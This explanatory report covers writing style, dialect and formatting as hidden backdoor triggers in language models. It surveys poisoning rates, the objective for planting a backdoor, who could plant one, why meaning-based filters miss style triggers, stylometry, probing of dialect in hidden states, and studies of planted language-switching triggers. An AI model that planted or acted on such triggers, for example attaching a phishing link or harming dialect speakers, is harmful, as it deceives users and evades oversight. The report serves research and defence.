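# Writing Style, Dialect and Formatting as Hidden Triggers for Unsafe Behaviour in Language Models

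## What a style trigger is

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most chat assistants are language models whose developers have trained them further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes such a model behave normally until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then misbehave. In early backdoored text models, the trigger was an odd word or a fixed sentence, which a careful reader could spot. Researchers have since shown that a way of writing can also be a trigger, such as a dialect, a formal tone, a habit of punctuation or a page layout. This is called a style trigger, where "style" refers to how a text is written rather than what it means.

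A customer can ask a train company's chat assistant the same harmless question in different styles. In plain English, it might be "How do I get a refund for a train ticket I never used?" In a legal register (a register is a variety of language tied to a situation), it becomes "The holder of an unused rail ticket hereby requests particulars of the procedure for reimbursement." In African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own regular grammar, it could be "I ain't never used this train ticket. How I get my money back?" Suppose the assistant gives all three the same correct answer, but adds a link to a site that steals card details when it answers the legal version. The requests ask for the same thing, so their meaning cannot explain the difference. Two prompts that share a meaning and differ only in style form a matched pair, the basic tool for isolating a style trigger.

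An older kind of backdoor, triggered by a fixed phrase, is a simpler example. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggested a wrong city. In a fraction of the examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user's mistake. The finished model corrects the user's mistake unless the phrase is present, in which case it agrees. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

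### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has altered, so 50 altered examples in a set of 5,000 make a rate of 1%. The rate can be misleading for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share, and that 250 were enough to poison models of every size they trained.

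Two further numbers, the attack success rate and the false trigger rate, describe the finished model. Suppose a tester sends the train company's assistant 1,000 requests in legal prose and 1,000 ordinary ones. If the bad link appears in 930 replies to the legal prose and 12 replies to the ordinary requests, the attack success rate is 93% and the false trigger rate is 1.2%. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a real test of this kind, with 1,000 triggered and 5,000 general-purpose queries. Its triggers, which were combinations of words, worked more than 94% of the time. Combinations of two or more words went off by mistake on at most about 0.3% of ordinary queries.

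A false trigger rate of 1.2% is too high for an attacker. If one message in a thousand is written in legal prose, a million messages contain 1,000 triggered ones, of which 930 get the bad link, and 999,000 ordinary ones, of which nearly 12,000 do. Most complaints would come from people who wrote plainly, and the company would soon investigate. The attacker also needs the model to keep working well on ordinary prompts, so studies report clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model handles correctly.

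For a style trigger, the measured false trigger rate depends heavily on which ordinary prompts the tester picks. If they are all plain questions, the rate will look low even if the model reacts to every formal letter. Souly and colleagues tested their word triggers against similar-looking strings that were not the trigger. The equivalent for legal prose would be business letters or academic writing. Testing only on plain prompts also leaves out people who always write in the trigger style, such as solicitors or dialect speakers. A backdoor keyed to African American English (AAE) could have a false trigger rate near zero on plain prompts and still activate on nearly every message from people who speak it.

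### The training objective

Planting a backdoor means training for two results at once. The survey by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, sets out the usual order of work. The attacker chooses a trigger, adds it to some of the examples, replaces their answers with the unwanted output, and trains on the mixture of altered and unaltered data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how far each answer falls from the desired one. The objective in Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, comes to this in slightly simplified notation:

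$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{\theta}(x),\,y)\big]\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{\theta}(s(x)),\,y_{t})\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* its proper answer, *f* the model with parameters θ, *L* the loss, and 𝔼 an average over examples. The function *s* adds the trigger to a prompt, and *yₜ* is the target output, the answer the attacker wants. The first term trains the model to answer clean prompts properly, and the second trains it to give the target output on triggered ones. The weight α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. A style trigger differs from a rare-word trigger only in *s*, which rewrites the whole prompt instead of inserting a word. In Wei and colleagues' attack, the target output is the proper answer with the attacker's text attached, so even a triggered reply can be mostly helpful.

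An attacker who supplies only data cannot set α, but the poisoning rate takes its place. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. If a share *p* of them is poisoned, that average equals (1 − *p*) times the clean loss plus *p* times the poisoned loss. Standard tests fail to find backdoors because, without the trigger, they measure only the clean loss, which the model was trained to keep low.

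### From rare words to styles

Text backdoors have developed largely through changes to the function *s*. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers that used a small patch on a picture as its trigger. Later attacks on text inserted rare tokens such as "cf" or whole sentences, as in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019). These insertions tend to damage the text. For example, a stray "cf" makes a question improbable as English, so a program that scores fluency can find it.

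In 2021 researchers published attacks that rewrote sentences instead of inserting a trigger into them. One rephrased sentences into a fixed syntactic pattern, and another rewrote them in styles such as poetry or biblical prose. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, calls inserted characters and sentences explicit triggers, and style and syntax implicit ones. The early attacks relied on specialised style-transfer programs, which change a text's style but keep its meaning. Large language models now do this more fluently, and the range of styles used as triggers has grown. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used African American English (AAE). Wei and colleagues added legal, informal and step-by-step prose in April 2026, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* used emotional tone in May 2026.

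These features fall into four kinds, set out here beside the two older types of trigger.

| Trigger | What the model reacts to | The refund request carrying it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Grammar and vocabulary shared by a group of speakers | I ain't never used this train ticket. How I get my money back? |
| Register and tone | Wording that fits a situation, or a feeling the wording conveys | The holder of an unused rail ticket hereby requests particulars of the procedure for reimbursement. |
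| Typography | Characters, capitals, spacing, punctuation | how do i get a refund for a train ticket i never used?? |
| Layout | Lists, headings, line breaks, order on the page | 1. Unused train ticket. 2. Refund wanted. 3. How? |
| Rare word | One inserted string | cf How do I get a refund for a train ticket I never used? |
| Topic | A subject or a name | How do I get a refund for a ticket to Geneva I never used? |

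These categories overlap. Step-by-step prose falls between register and layout, and writers of a dialect often have their own spellings. Dialect differs from the other categories socially because it is how a group of people ordinarily talk and write, whereas a lawyer can drop the legal register after work.

A style trigger is spread across many words, as Abbas and colleagues point out, so each poisoned example looks like an ordinary sentence written in an unusual manner. A rare-word trigger is easier to remove because it sits in one place, and a defender who knows the word can search for it. Style also comes in degrees. A request can be slightly or very legalistic, and the model starts to react somewhere in between. Innocent people also write in these styles and can set off the bad behaviour by accident. The same can happen when a trigger is a common word. In *Compiling Activation Steering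 into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), the trigger "here" set off the bad behaviour on a great many ordinary prompts.

A topic trigger depends on what the prompt is about. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the phrase "Joe Biden" made a model fail. A question about Biden has to refer to him, but a refund request doesn't have to be written in legal prose. Changing the topic and the style separately can distinguish the two kinds of trigger. A style trigger should keep working when the same style is used for a different topic, but stop working when the same topic is written about in another style.

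Style and meaning are harder to separate in real data. Legal prose, for example, is mostly about legal matters, so a model could learn either the style or the topic. Wei and colleagues treat style as independent of meaning, but this does not always hold. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues scored how close poisoned sentences stayed to their originals, and found that an early style-transfer attack preserved far less of the meaning than inserting a rare word did. Better rewriting tools should narrow the gap, but a study of a style trigger still has to show that its matched pairs have the same meaning.

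### Who could create one

The attacker could be a supplier of training data. Developers take text from the public web and pay outside contractors for examples. Souly and colleagues consider both possible routes for an attack, though they note that the contractor route is less well studied. The US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change the pages' contents. Such an attacker usually doesn't know which model will be trained on the data or how, and can influence the model only through the examples.

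The supplier of a finished model has much more control. Wei and colleagues imagine a company that downloads a model to handle its incoming email and support tickets. The supplier has planted a backdoor in the model, and later sends the company a ticket with a few sentences in a biblical or poetic style. The model's summary or draft reply then contains the supplier's link, and staff may forward it to customers. An attacker who uses a dialect as the trigger doesn't need to write to the model, because people who speak the dialect set off the backdoor themselves. They may also be the people it harms.

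Cui and colleagues separate models that buyers use for a set task from general-purpose models that buyers fine-tune first. A backdoor in a general-purpose model has to survive that fine-tuning. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning and even additional safety training, but Souly and colleagues saw a planted behaviour slowly weaken as they continued training on clean text.

A style trigger can also form without anyone planting it. Suppose the train company fine-tunes its assistant on old correspondence in which one overworked team brushed off every formal complaint. The model may learn to brush off people who write formally. The second term of the formula describes this unplanted trigger just as well, because training still rewards the model for answering a particular style badly. NIST cites a finding that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features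 of the data without assumptions about the attack. An auditor who finds that a model reacts to formal prose therefore cannot conclude from that alone that someone attacked it. Accidental cues can also determine when a model shows emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that sometimes follows fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example.

### Where filters sit

A content filter screens text by its meaning. Developers can apply one to training data before the model learns from it, to prompts before they reach the model, and to answers before they reach the user.

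A filter that classifies prompts only by meaning cannot detect a style trigger in the prompt, because it treats two prompts with the same meaning identically. The refund request is harmless in plain English, so the filter also treats the version in legal prose as harmless. A stricter threshold does not help, because it affects both versions equally.

The other two filters have a better chance of catching an attack, since they also receive the bad output. Abbas and colleagues paired AAE prompts with toxic, stereotyped answers, and a toxicity filter on the training data could catch many of those answers without detecting the dialect. A proper answer with an ordinary-looking link attached is much harder to catch, both in the training data and in the reply. NIST warns that finding poisoned examples in a large corpus may be very hard, and that cleaning methods do worse when the attacker controls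 only a small fraction of it.

A defender could also have the filter check style. The filter would then have to classify some styles as suspicious, and many people write in those styles for ordinary reasons.

### Learned triggers and persuasive prompts

An unusual writing style can also cause unsafe behaviour in a model that nobody has tampered with. NIST sorts attackers by what they control. A backdoor requires control over the training data or the model, while a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, requires only the ability to send prompts. Some jailbreaks put a request into a form the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover. Others tell the model to reply in a certain style, which NIST calls style injection. This is an instruction to the model and involves no learned rule about how the user writes.

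Wei and colleagues also built backdoors that fall between the two, using hidden system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the user's message. The hidden prompt tells the model to add the attacker's text whenever a request is written in the chosen style. To the user this looks exactly like a trained backdoor, but the model's parameters are unchanged and the rule no longer applies once the prompt is removed.

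Researchers can distinguish a learned trigger from an ordinary effect of style by running the same prompts through a model trained without the poisoned examples. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, did this with text classifiers and proposed subtracting the clean model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. On a sentiment dataset, biblical rewriting caused the clean model to give about 80% of the test sentences the attacker's label, compared with 95% for the poisoned model. When the trigger was an inserted rare word, the figures were about 9% and 100%. Most of the style attack's apparent success was therefore not due to a backdoor. Some rewritten sentences were too unlike the training data for the classifier to handle, and in others the rewriting had changed the sentiment, so the attacker's label was correct.

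If a clean model already fails 80% of the time, poisoning can add at most 20 percentage points, so a small difference between the clean and poisoned models' failure rates does not prove that the poisoned model learned the trigger weakly. Measuring the difference also requires a clean version of the model, which a company that has downloaded a finished model may not have.

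## How style is measured and how models represent it

A style trigger can work only if the model can recognise the style, and often no single word identifies it. The legal version of the refund request contains "hereby", but a lawyer could leave that word out and still sound like a lawyer. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can distinguish styles without such a word by adding up many small differences in how often people make ordinary choices. Its main use is to work out who wrote a text.

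### Counting common words

The best-known early case concerns the Federalist Papers, 1780s essays supporting the US constitution. Historians disagreed over whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "upon" that appear whatever the subject. Hamilton often wrote "upon", for example, while Madison rarely did. The combined counts suggested that Madison wrote the disputed essays.

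Function words are frequent, so a moderate sample gives a usable estimate of their rates. In 2002, Baayen and colleagues used them to tell apart the writing of eight Dutch literature students, who all wrote on the same fixed topics. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports 81.5% accuracy in choosing between two students using counts of 60 function words, and 88.1% using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

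Also in 2002, John Burrows published a simple distance between texts, now known as Burrows's Delta. For texts *A* and *B* and a list of *n* common words, it is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\big|,\qquad z_i(T)=\frac{f_i(T)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here *fᵢ(T)* is the rate of word *i* in text *T*, *μᵢ* is the word's average rate in a background collection of texts, and *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of that rate, the usual spread around the average. The z-score measures how unusual a text's rate is for that word. The table gives an invented example with two letters to the train company, using rates per 1,000 words.

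| Word | Average | Spread | Letter A | Letter B | z for A | z for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 75 | 55 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| of | 30 | 6 | 36 | 27 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| you | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The three differences add up to 6.5, so Delta is 6.5 / 3, or about 2.2. In raw counts "the" separates the two letters most, but its rate varies a good deal between letters in general. After dividing by the spread, "you" separates them more. If a third letter has z-scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.7, its Delta is about 0.3 from letter A and 1.9 from letter B, so an analyst choosing between the two writers would pick the writer of letter A.

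Real analyses use many more words. Most versions of Delta work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent ones, according to Wang. Evert and colleagues found in 2017 that newer versions do better mainly because they scale each text's vector of z-scores to the same length. A writer is identifiable mostly from which words they use more or less often than average, and much less from how far those rates are from the average.

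### Adding up weak cues

Cues that mean little individually can be strong evidence together. Suppose ten features, such as long sentences, few contractions and frequent use of "shall", are each twice as likely in legal prose as in ordinary letters. If the features are independent within each style, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{legal}\mid c_1,\dots,c_{10})}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid c_1,\dots,c_{10})}=\frac{P(\text{legal})}{P(\text{ordinary})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{P(c_i\mid\text{legal})}{P(c_i\mid\text{ordinary})}$$

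For a letter that shows all ten, the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Even starting odds would therefore become about 1,000 to 1 in favour of legal prose. If only one letter in a thousand is legal, as in the train company example, the same evidence brings the odds to about even.

Few letters show all ten cues, though. Suppose each cue appears in 40% of legal letters and 20% of ordinary ones. Each cue present then doubles the odds that the letter is legal, and each missing cue multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. A typical legal letter has four of the ten cues, which gives 2⁴ × 0.75⁶, or about 3 to 1. A longer text with forty of a hundred such cues gives about 35,000 to 1.

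Real cues are also rarely independent, and a classifier that treats them as if they were will be far too confident. A solicitor who pastes in a standard opening adds "hereby", "the undersigned" and a very long sentence all at once. If the ten cues came in five pairs that always appeared together, a letter with all ten would have odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If all ten always appeared together, they would count as a single cue, and the odds would be only 2 to 1.

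Authorship attribution is less reliable on short texts. Eder (2015) estimated that reliable attribution needs about 5,000 words of an English novel, and found that more than 60% of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, also warn that short texts such as social media posts often give unreliable evidence.

Most prompts are much shorter than that, but style triggers may still work because detecting one is easier than naming one author among many. Wang cites a test by Luyckx and Daelemans in which the same method, based on three-character sequences, was right about 80% of the time with two candidate authors and about 11% with 145. A backdoor needs only a yes-or-no decision, and the attacker can pick a style that differs sharply from ordinary prompts.

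### Learned style embeddings

Many recent methods learn the relevant features from data instead of using a list written by hand. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and similar texts get similar lists. An embedding trained on meaning puts the plain refund request close to its legal version. A style embedding should instead put the legal version close to other legal prose on any topic.

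Researchers usually train style embeddings contrastively. They give the model an anchor text *A₁*, a second text *A₂* by the same author, and a text *B* by someone else. A common loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\;d(A_1,A_2)-d(A_1,B)+m\big)$$

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a chosen margin. The loss reaches zero once the anchor is closer to its author's other text than to the stranger's text by at least *m*.

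A model can reduce the loss here by recognising topic, for example when the author writes about football and the stranger about cooking. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Misam Abbas, 2025) describes how Wegmann and colleagues removed this shortcut in 2022 by choosing Reddit posts differently. The two posts by the same author came from different conversations, while the stranger's post came from the same conversation as the anchor. Matching posts by topic now gives the wrong answer, so the model has to rely on something else.

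The shortcut had a large effect on scores. Wegmann and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random same-author pair above a random different-author pair, where guessing scores 0.5. A model trained without the control scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data, but 0.58 when each of those pairs came from a single conversation.

A more direct test uses texts whose style and meaning are both known. The model is given a text and chooses between two alternatives, one with the same style but different content, and one with the same content in a different style. Random choice would pick the style match half the time. Wang reports that Wegmann and colleagues' uncontrolled model picked it 24% of the time and the controlled one 42%, so both still chose the content match more often.

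*STEB* (2026), a benchmark of 96 datasets in seven languages, points to a trade-off between finding texts by the same author and measuring style independently of content. LUAR, an embedding trained on authors without topic control, was best at finding texts by the same author, scoring 77.6 out of 100, but scored only 0.106 on independence from content. The topic-controlled embedding scored 0.323 on independence but 45.9 on finding authors. What authors write about therefore probably helps to identify them. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose embedding, ranked poorly on the benchmark. Such embeddings learn mostly from tasks about meaning, where style helps less.

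The dimensions of an ordinary embedding are unlabelled, so people can't read off what it has learned. In *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) built a style embedding with 768 labelled dimensions. Each is the estimated probability that a statement such as "The author is using an emoji" fits the text. The labels make it possible to see when content leaks into the embedding. For one post, the top statement was that the author was discussing a television show. The underlying model was also weak on dialect. Its scores for African American English (AAE) correlated with the reference labels at only 0.238, compared with 0.788 for sentiment in Yelp reviews.

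### One model per author

A language model can also measure style by how well it predicts a text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on the books of a single writer. The eight writers included Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Every model received the same amount of text, 643,041 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers held back one book per writer for testing. They then computed each model's cross-entropy loss on the test books:

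$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This loss is the average surprisal per token over a text of *N* tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The researchers attributed each book to the writer whose model had the lowest loss, and they were right every time in ten repetitions. For seven of the eight writers, the difference was statistically clear after one or two rounds of training.

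They then retrained the models on three reduced versions of the books. They replaced every function word with a placeholder in the first, every content word with a placeholder in the second, and every word with a grammatical label such as "noun" in the third.

| What the models received | Writers reliably distinguished |
|---|---|
| Full text | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 |
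| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 |

Each reduced version did significantly worse than the full text, so the signal is spread across several kinds of choice. The difference between the content-word and function-word results was not statistically significant. With parts of speech alone, the average result across writers was indistinguishable from no effect. The content-word result is hard to interpret because a writer's content words include the names and settings of a recurring series as well as favourite synonyms.

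The conditions were also favourable, because Stropkay and colleagues had whole books and only eight candidate writers, and each writer's books were mostly in one genre. They converted all the text to lower case, so capitalisation could not affect the results.

### Whether style can be separated from content

In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) doubt that style can be fully separated from content, though they treat the question as open. They point to earlier researchers who found it hard to change a text's style without changing its content. They also cite Mikros and Argiri, who studied two Greek journalists writing about culture and politics and found that supposedly topic-neutral measures varied with the topic. Wang reports that topic affected four of the ten frequent function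 words.

Mikros and Argiri's data also show that style can be partly separated from topic. When they kept only 22 measures that seemed topic-neutral, a classifier's accuracy at guessing the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, which is chance. Its accuracy at guessing the journalist fell only from 96% to 93%.

Content words also carry style, as when a writer chooses "purchase" over "buy". Zhu and Jurgens found that a model restricted to content words matched Amazon reviews to their writers about as well as a model with the content words masked. The linguist Jack Grieve argues that apparent personal style consists of small differences in register. In his example, two columnists at one newspaper differed in style mainly because one told stories and the other explained things.

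*Style or Content?* (2026) trains a classifier to identify English translations of the Bible, which give the same verses in different styles. When content perfectly predicted the translation during training, the classifier scored 94.9% on a test where that link still held and 55.3% on one where it didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. When content didn't help predict the translation during training, the classifier scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests.

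So a model can learn style separately from content, but it may not when content is an easier cue, as it could be in legal prose about legal matters. A backdoor can still work if the model separates the two imperfectly, because it needs only some feature that marked the poisoned examples in training and appears again in later prompts.

Miralles-González and colleagues propose a practical way to measure whether texts share a style. A language model first rewrites each text in a neutral style. A second model then receives one neutral version paired with its original, along with the neutral version of another text, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to that other text's original. Because the neutral version already supplies the meaning, the example helps mainly if its style is similar. On a 2019 test with fan fiction, their eight-billion-parameter model identified the right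 author 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a style embedding called STAR. They do not claim that a truly neutral style exists, only that the procedure is useful.

### Paraphrase, genre and disguise

Rewriting a text removes much more of its stylistic evidence than light editing does. Uluslu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 450 essays by learners of English from nine language backgrounds, as Wang describes. A classifier identified the writer's first language 88.9% of the time from the original essays and 85.1% of the time after a person had corrected only the errors. Accuracy fell to 64.9% after a language model had corrected the grammar more freely, and to 28.7% after a full paraphrase, which is still well above the roughly 11% expected from guessing.

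Accuracy after a rewrite is also an unreliable sign of whether an author's style survived. Malik and Awan found that heavy rewriting cut LUAR's accuracy at identifying authors by 66.5 percentage points on blogs but made no significant difference on Reuters news articles. Each Reuters journalist covered one subject, which the rewriting did not change, so LUAR could still have identified the journalists by subject.

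Authorship classifiers usually lose more accuracy when the genre changes than when the topic changes. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues had 21 students write in six genres on six topics. A classifier identified the writer 94% of the time when the topic was missing from its training data, and 82% of the time when the genre was missing. For nine writers who used both classical and vernacular Chinese, models trained on one register performed near chance on the other. Stylometrists regard this variation as interference because they want to identify the person. A style trigger keyed to a register depends on the same variation, so the strength of genre and register effects makes such triggers more plausible.

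Attempts to disguise writing style give mixed results because hiding a style and copying one are different tasks. Alperin and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary language models, asked to paraphrase, defeated one authorship checker in 83% and 92% of attempts. Impersonating a chosen author succeeded 78% of the time on fan fiction. But Zeng and Nini found in 2026 that GPT-4o's imitations of real people's emails and messages failed to get past established checkers. An attacker using a style trigger has an easier job than an impersonator, because the prompt only has to read as legal or biblical prose, not as the work of a particular writer.

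### Style inside a language model

A chat model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer of the model updates. To find out whether hidden states contain information about style, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts style from those numbers alone.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) did this for AAE and Standard American English (SAE). Yang first used a separate embedding model to check that the texts in each matched pair had the same meaning. Tweets in AAE and their SAE rewrites had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with about 0.41 for unrelated texts.

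Yang nevertheless found that a probe could tell the two dialects apart almost perfectly from the hidden states of chat models. On matched reasoning problems, a probe on the hidden state at the point where the model gives its answer identified the dialect at least 99% of the time in each of nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. This could have been because the models split AAE spellings into different pieces, such as "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe, so Yang also fed the text in one character at a time. Accuracy remained above 86% in every model, so the splitting explains only a small part of the result.

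A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Steering experiments, which change the hidden states and observe the output, provide causal evidence. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes one such experiment on six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer *l*, the researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states *h* of 7,000 matched pairs:

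$$\bar{\Delta}_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_l(x_i^{\text{AAE}})-h_l(x_i^{\text{SAE}})\Big)$$

The result is a "dialect direction", which points from SAE towards AAE. Before steering, all six models favoured SAE continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. Adding the direction at four selected layers made them match the dialect more often, and the improvement was about twice that of the best alternative method. Their SAE remained largely fluent. Models therefore carry a dialect signal that can change what they write, even without a planted backdoor.

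Grammar was important to this behaviour. The bias towards SAE was strongest after constructions such as "ain't nobody", in which two negatives express one negation. Dialects have their own grammatical rules, but the eight novelists mostly shared a standard written grammar, and parts of speech alone barely separated them.

Yang also compared gradients, which show how training on a text would change a model's parameters. In the untuned versions of the nine models, matched AAE and SAE texts produced less similar gradients than two unrelated SAE texts did. This suggests that training on AAE examples could change a model's behaviour in AAE while affecting SAE less, as a dialect backdoor requires, but Yang did not test backdoors. The May 2026 study of emotional triggers found that models also represent emotional style distinctly, with emotional texts forming clusters in hidden states.

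### A planted phrase that switches language

Two 2026 studies examine what happens inside a model when its input contains a planted trigger. Both use Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved, which are small components that move information from one position in the text to another. They ran each model once with the real trigger phrase and once with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then copied a single head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. In a separate test without any trigger,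 they used the same method to find the heads that respond when the preceding text is in French or German.

They compared the ten most important heads in each test with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Across three model sizes, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, which means that two sets of ten heads had three to six in common. Choosing heads at random would give an index below 0.01. The trigger therefore works partly through components the model already uses for ordinary French and German. The researchers also found that information about the trigger forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

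Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter model. Several attention heads in the early layers combine the phrase into a signal at the last position. Probes trained to tell French from English then classify the hidden state as English through much of the middle and later layers. But corrupting that one position at any layer stops the switch to French, so the signal must still be there. In the last layer, a block that processes each position separately turns the signal into French output and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

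These two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the groups measured different things. Lasnier and colleagues asked which components matter and found the trigger in those the model uses to process language. Kulumba and colleagues asked what a probe can detect at each layer and found layers, mainly 17 to 26, where language probes could not detect the trigger's signal. The three heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out as shared in this model are in later layers, 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues regard their results as confirming the earlier ones, because the signal and ordinary French converge by the end of the model.

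The two groups' results still partly disagree. Kulumba and colleagues found that individual components between layers 8 and 30, the range that contains the shared heads, made little useful contribution apart from an unstable effect at layer 17. The groups disabled the trigger differently, one with fake Latin phrases and the other mostly with random noise, which may explain the difference. Kulumba and colleagues also suggest that the hidden signal is at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. They acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in the layers concerned, so the geometric claim is less certain than the failure of the probes.

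The trigger in both studies is a fixed three-word Latin phrase, not a style. The words can come in almost any order, and five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time. But when Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the pieces within and between the words, the model still favoured French on only 12% of prompts. A style trigger has no fixed pieces, so the model would have to recognise it from cues across the whole prompt. Yang's probes suggest that models already combine such cues into a usable signal, at least for dialect. A style backdoor might therefore only need to connect that signal to a new output, whereas Gaperon first had to learn to recognise its Latin phrase. The Gaperon studies show that a backdoor can reuse existing mechanisms to produce its output, but they do not test whether a backdoor can also reuse existing mechanisms to detect its trigger.

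## Register, syntax and tone as planted triggers

An attacker plants a style trigger much like any other backdoor, but rewrites the poisoned training examples in a chosen style instead of inserting a trigger word. In the train company example, the attacker would rewrite some customer questions in legal prose, add the bad link to the answers to those questions, train the model on a mix of altered and ordinary examples, and test it on prompts with and without the legal style.

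These steps have changed little since 2021, but the results depend heavily on the style. Some styles trigger the behaviour reliably, while others barely work or set it off on ordinary messages.

### Early attacks on classifiers

The first experiments attacked classifiers, models that sort texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. The attacker's target output is therefore a label. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrote some training reviews in one style and labelled all the rewritten reviews positive. For each of five candidate styles, they trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish rewritten reviews from originals. They chose biblical prose, which BERT recognised best, and ran the attack with the other four styles for comparison.

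| Trigger style | BERT's accuracy at recognising it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Romantic poetry | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| Shakespearean | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Song lyrics | 92.6% | 91.5% |
| Tweets | 78.4% | 72.3% |

The style that BERT recognised worst was also by far the weakest trigger. A backdoor can't react reliably to a style the model has trouble recognising. Even biblical prose was harder to learn as a trigger than a rare word, which worked every time. The biblical backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews from 91.7% to 88.6%, while the rare-word backdoor reduced it only to 90.6%.

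Some of this success did not come from a backdoor, because biblical rewriting also misleads clean classifiers, as Shen and colleagues later showed. In a separate experiment in the 2021 study, Qi and colleagues also misled a clean BERT by rewriting each review in several styles until the model got it wrong or they had made 50 attempts. They succeeded 91.5% of the time. Human judges then read 200 of the successful rewrites and found that only 49.5% still expressed the original sentiment. This search favours rewrites that changed the sentiment, so such changes are probably less common in rewrites generally.

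*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), a second study with the same lead author, used sentence structure as the trigger. The researchers rewrote reviews to open with a subordinate clause. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". At a poisoning rate of 20%, BERT labelled 98.2% of negative reviews positive once they had this structure. The attack remains a standard test for defences, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* used the same structure in November 2026.

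The researchers picked this structure because only about 0.01% of the original training sentences had it. Across the six structures they compared, attack success rose steadily with rarity, from 88.9% for the most common to 96.9% for the rarest. A common structure appears in many correctly labelled training sentences, which weakens its connection to the attacker's label.

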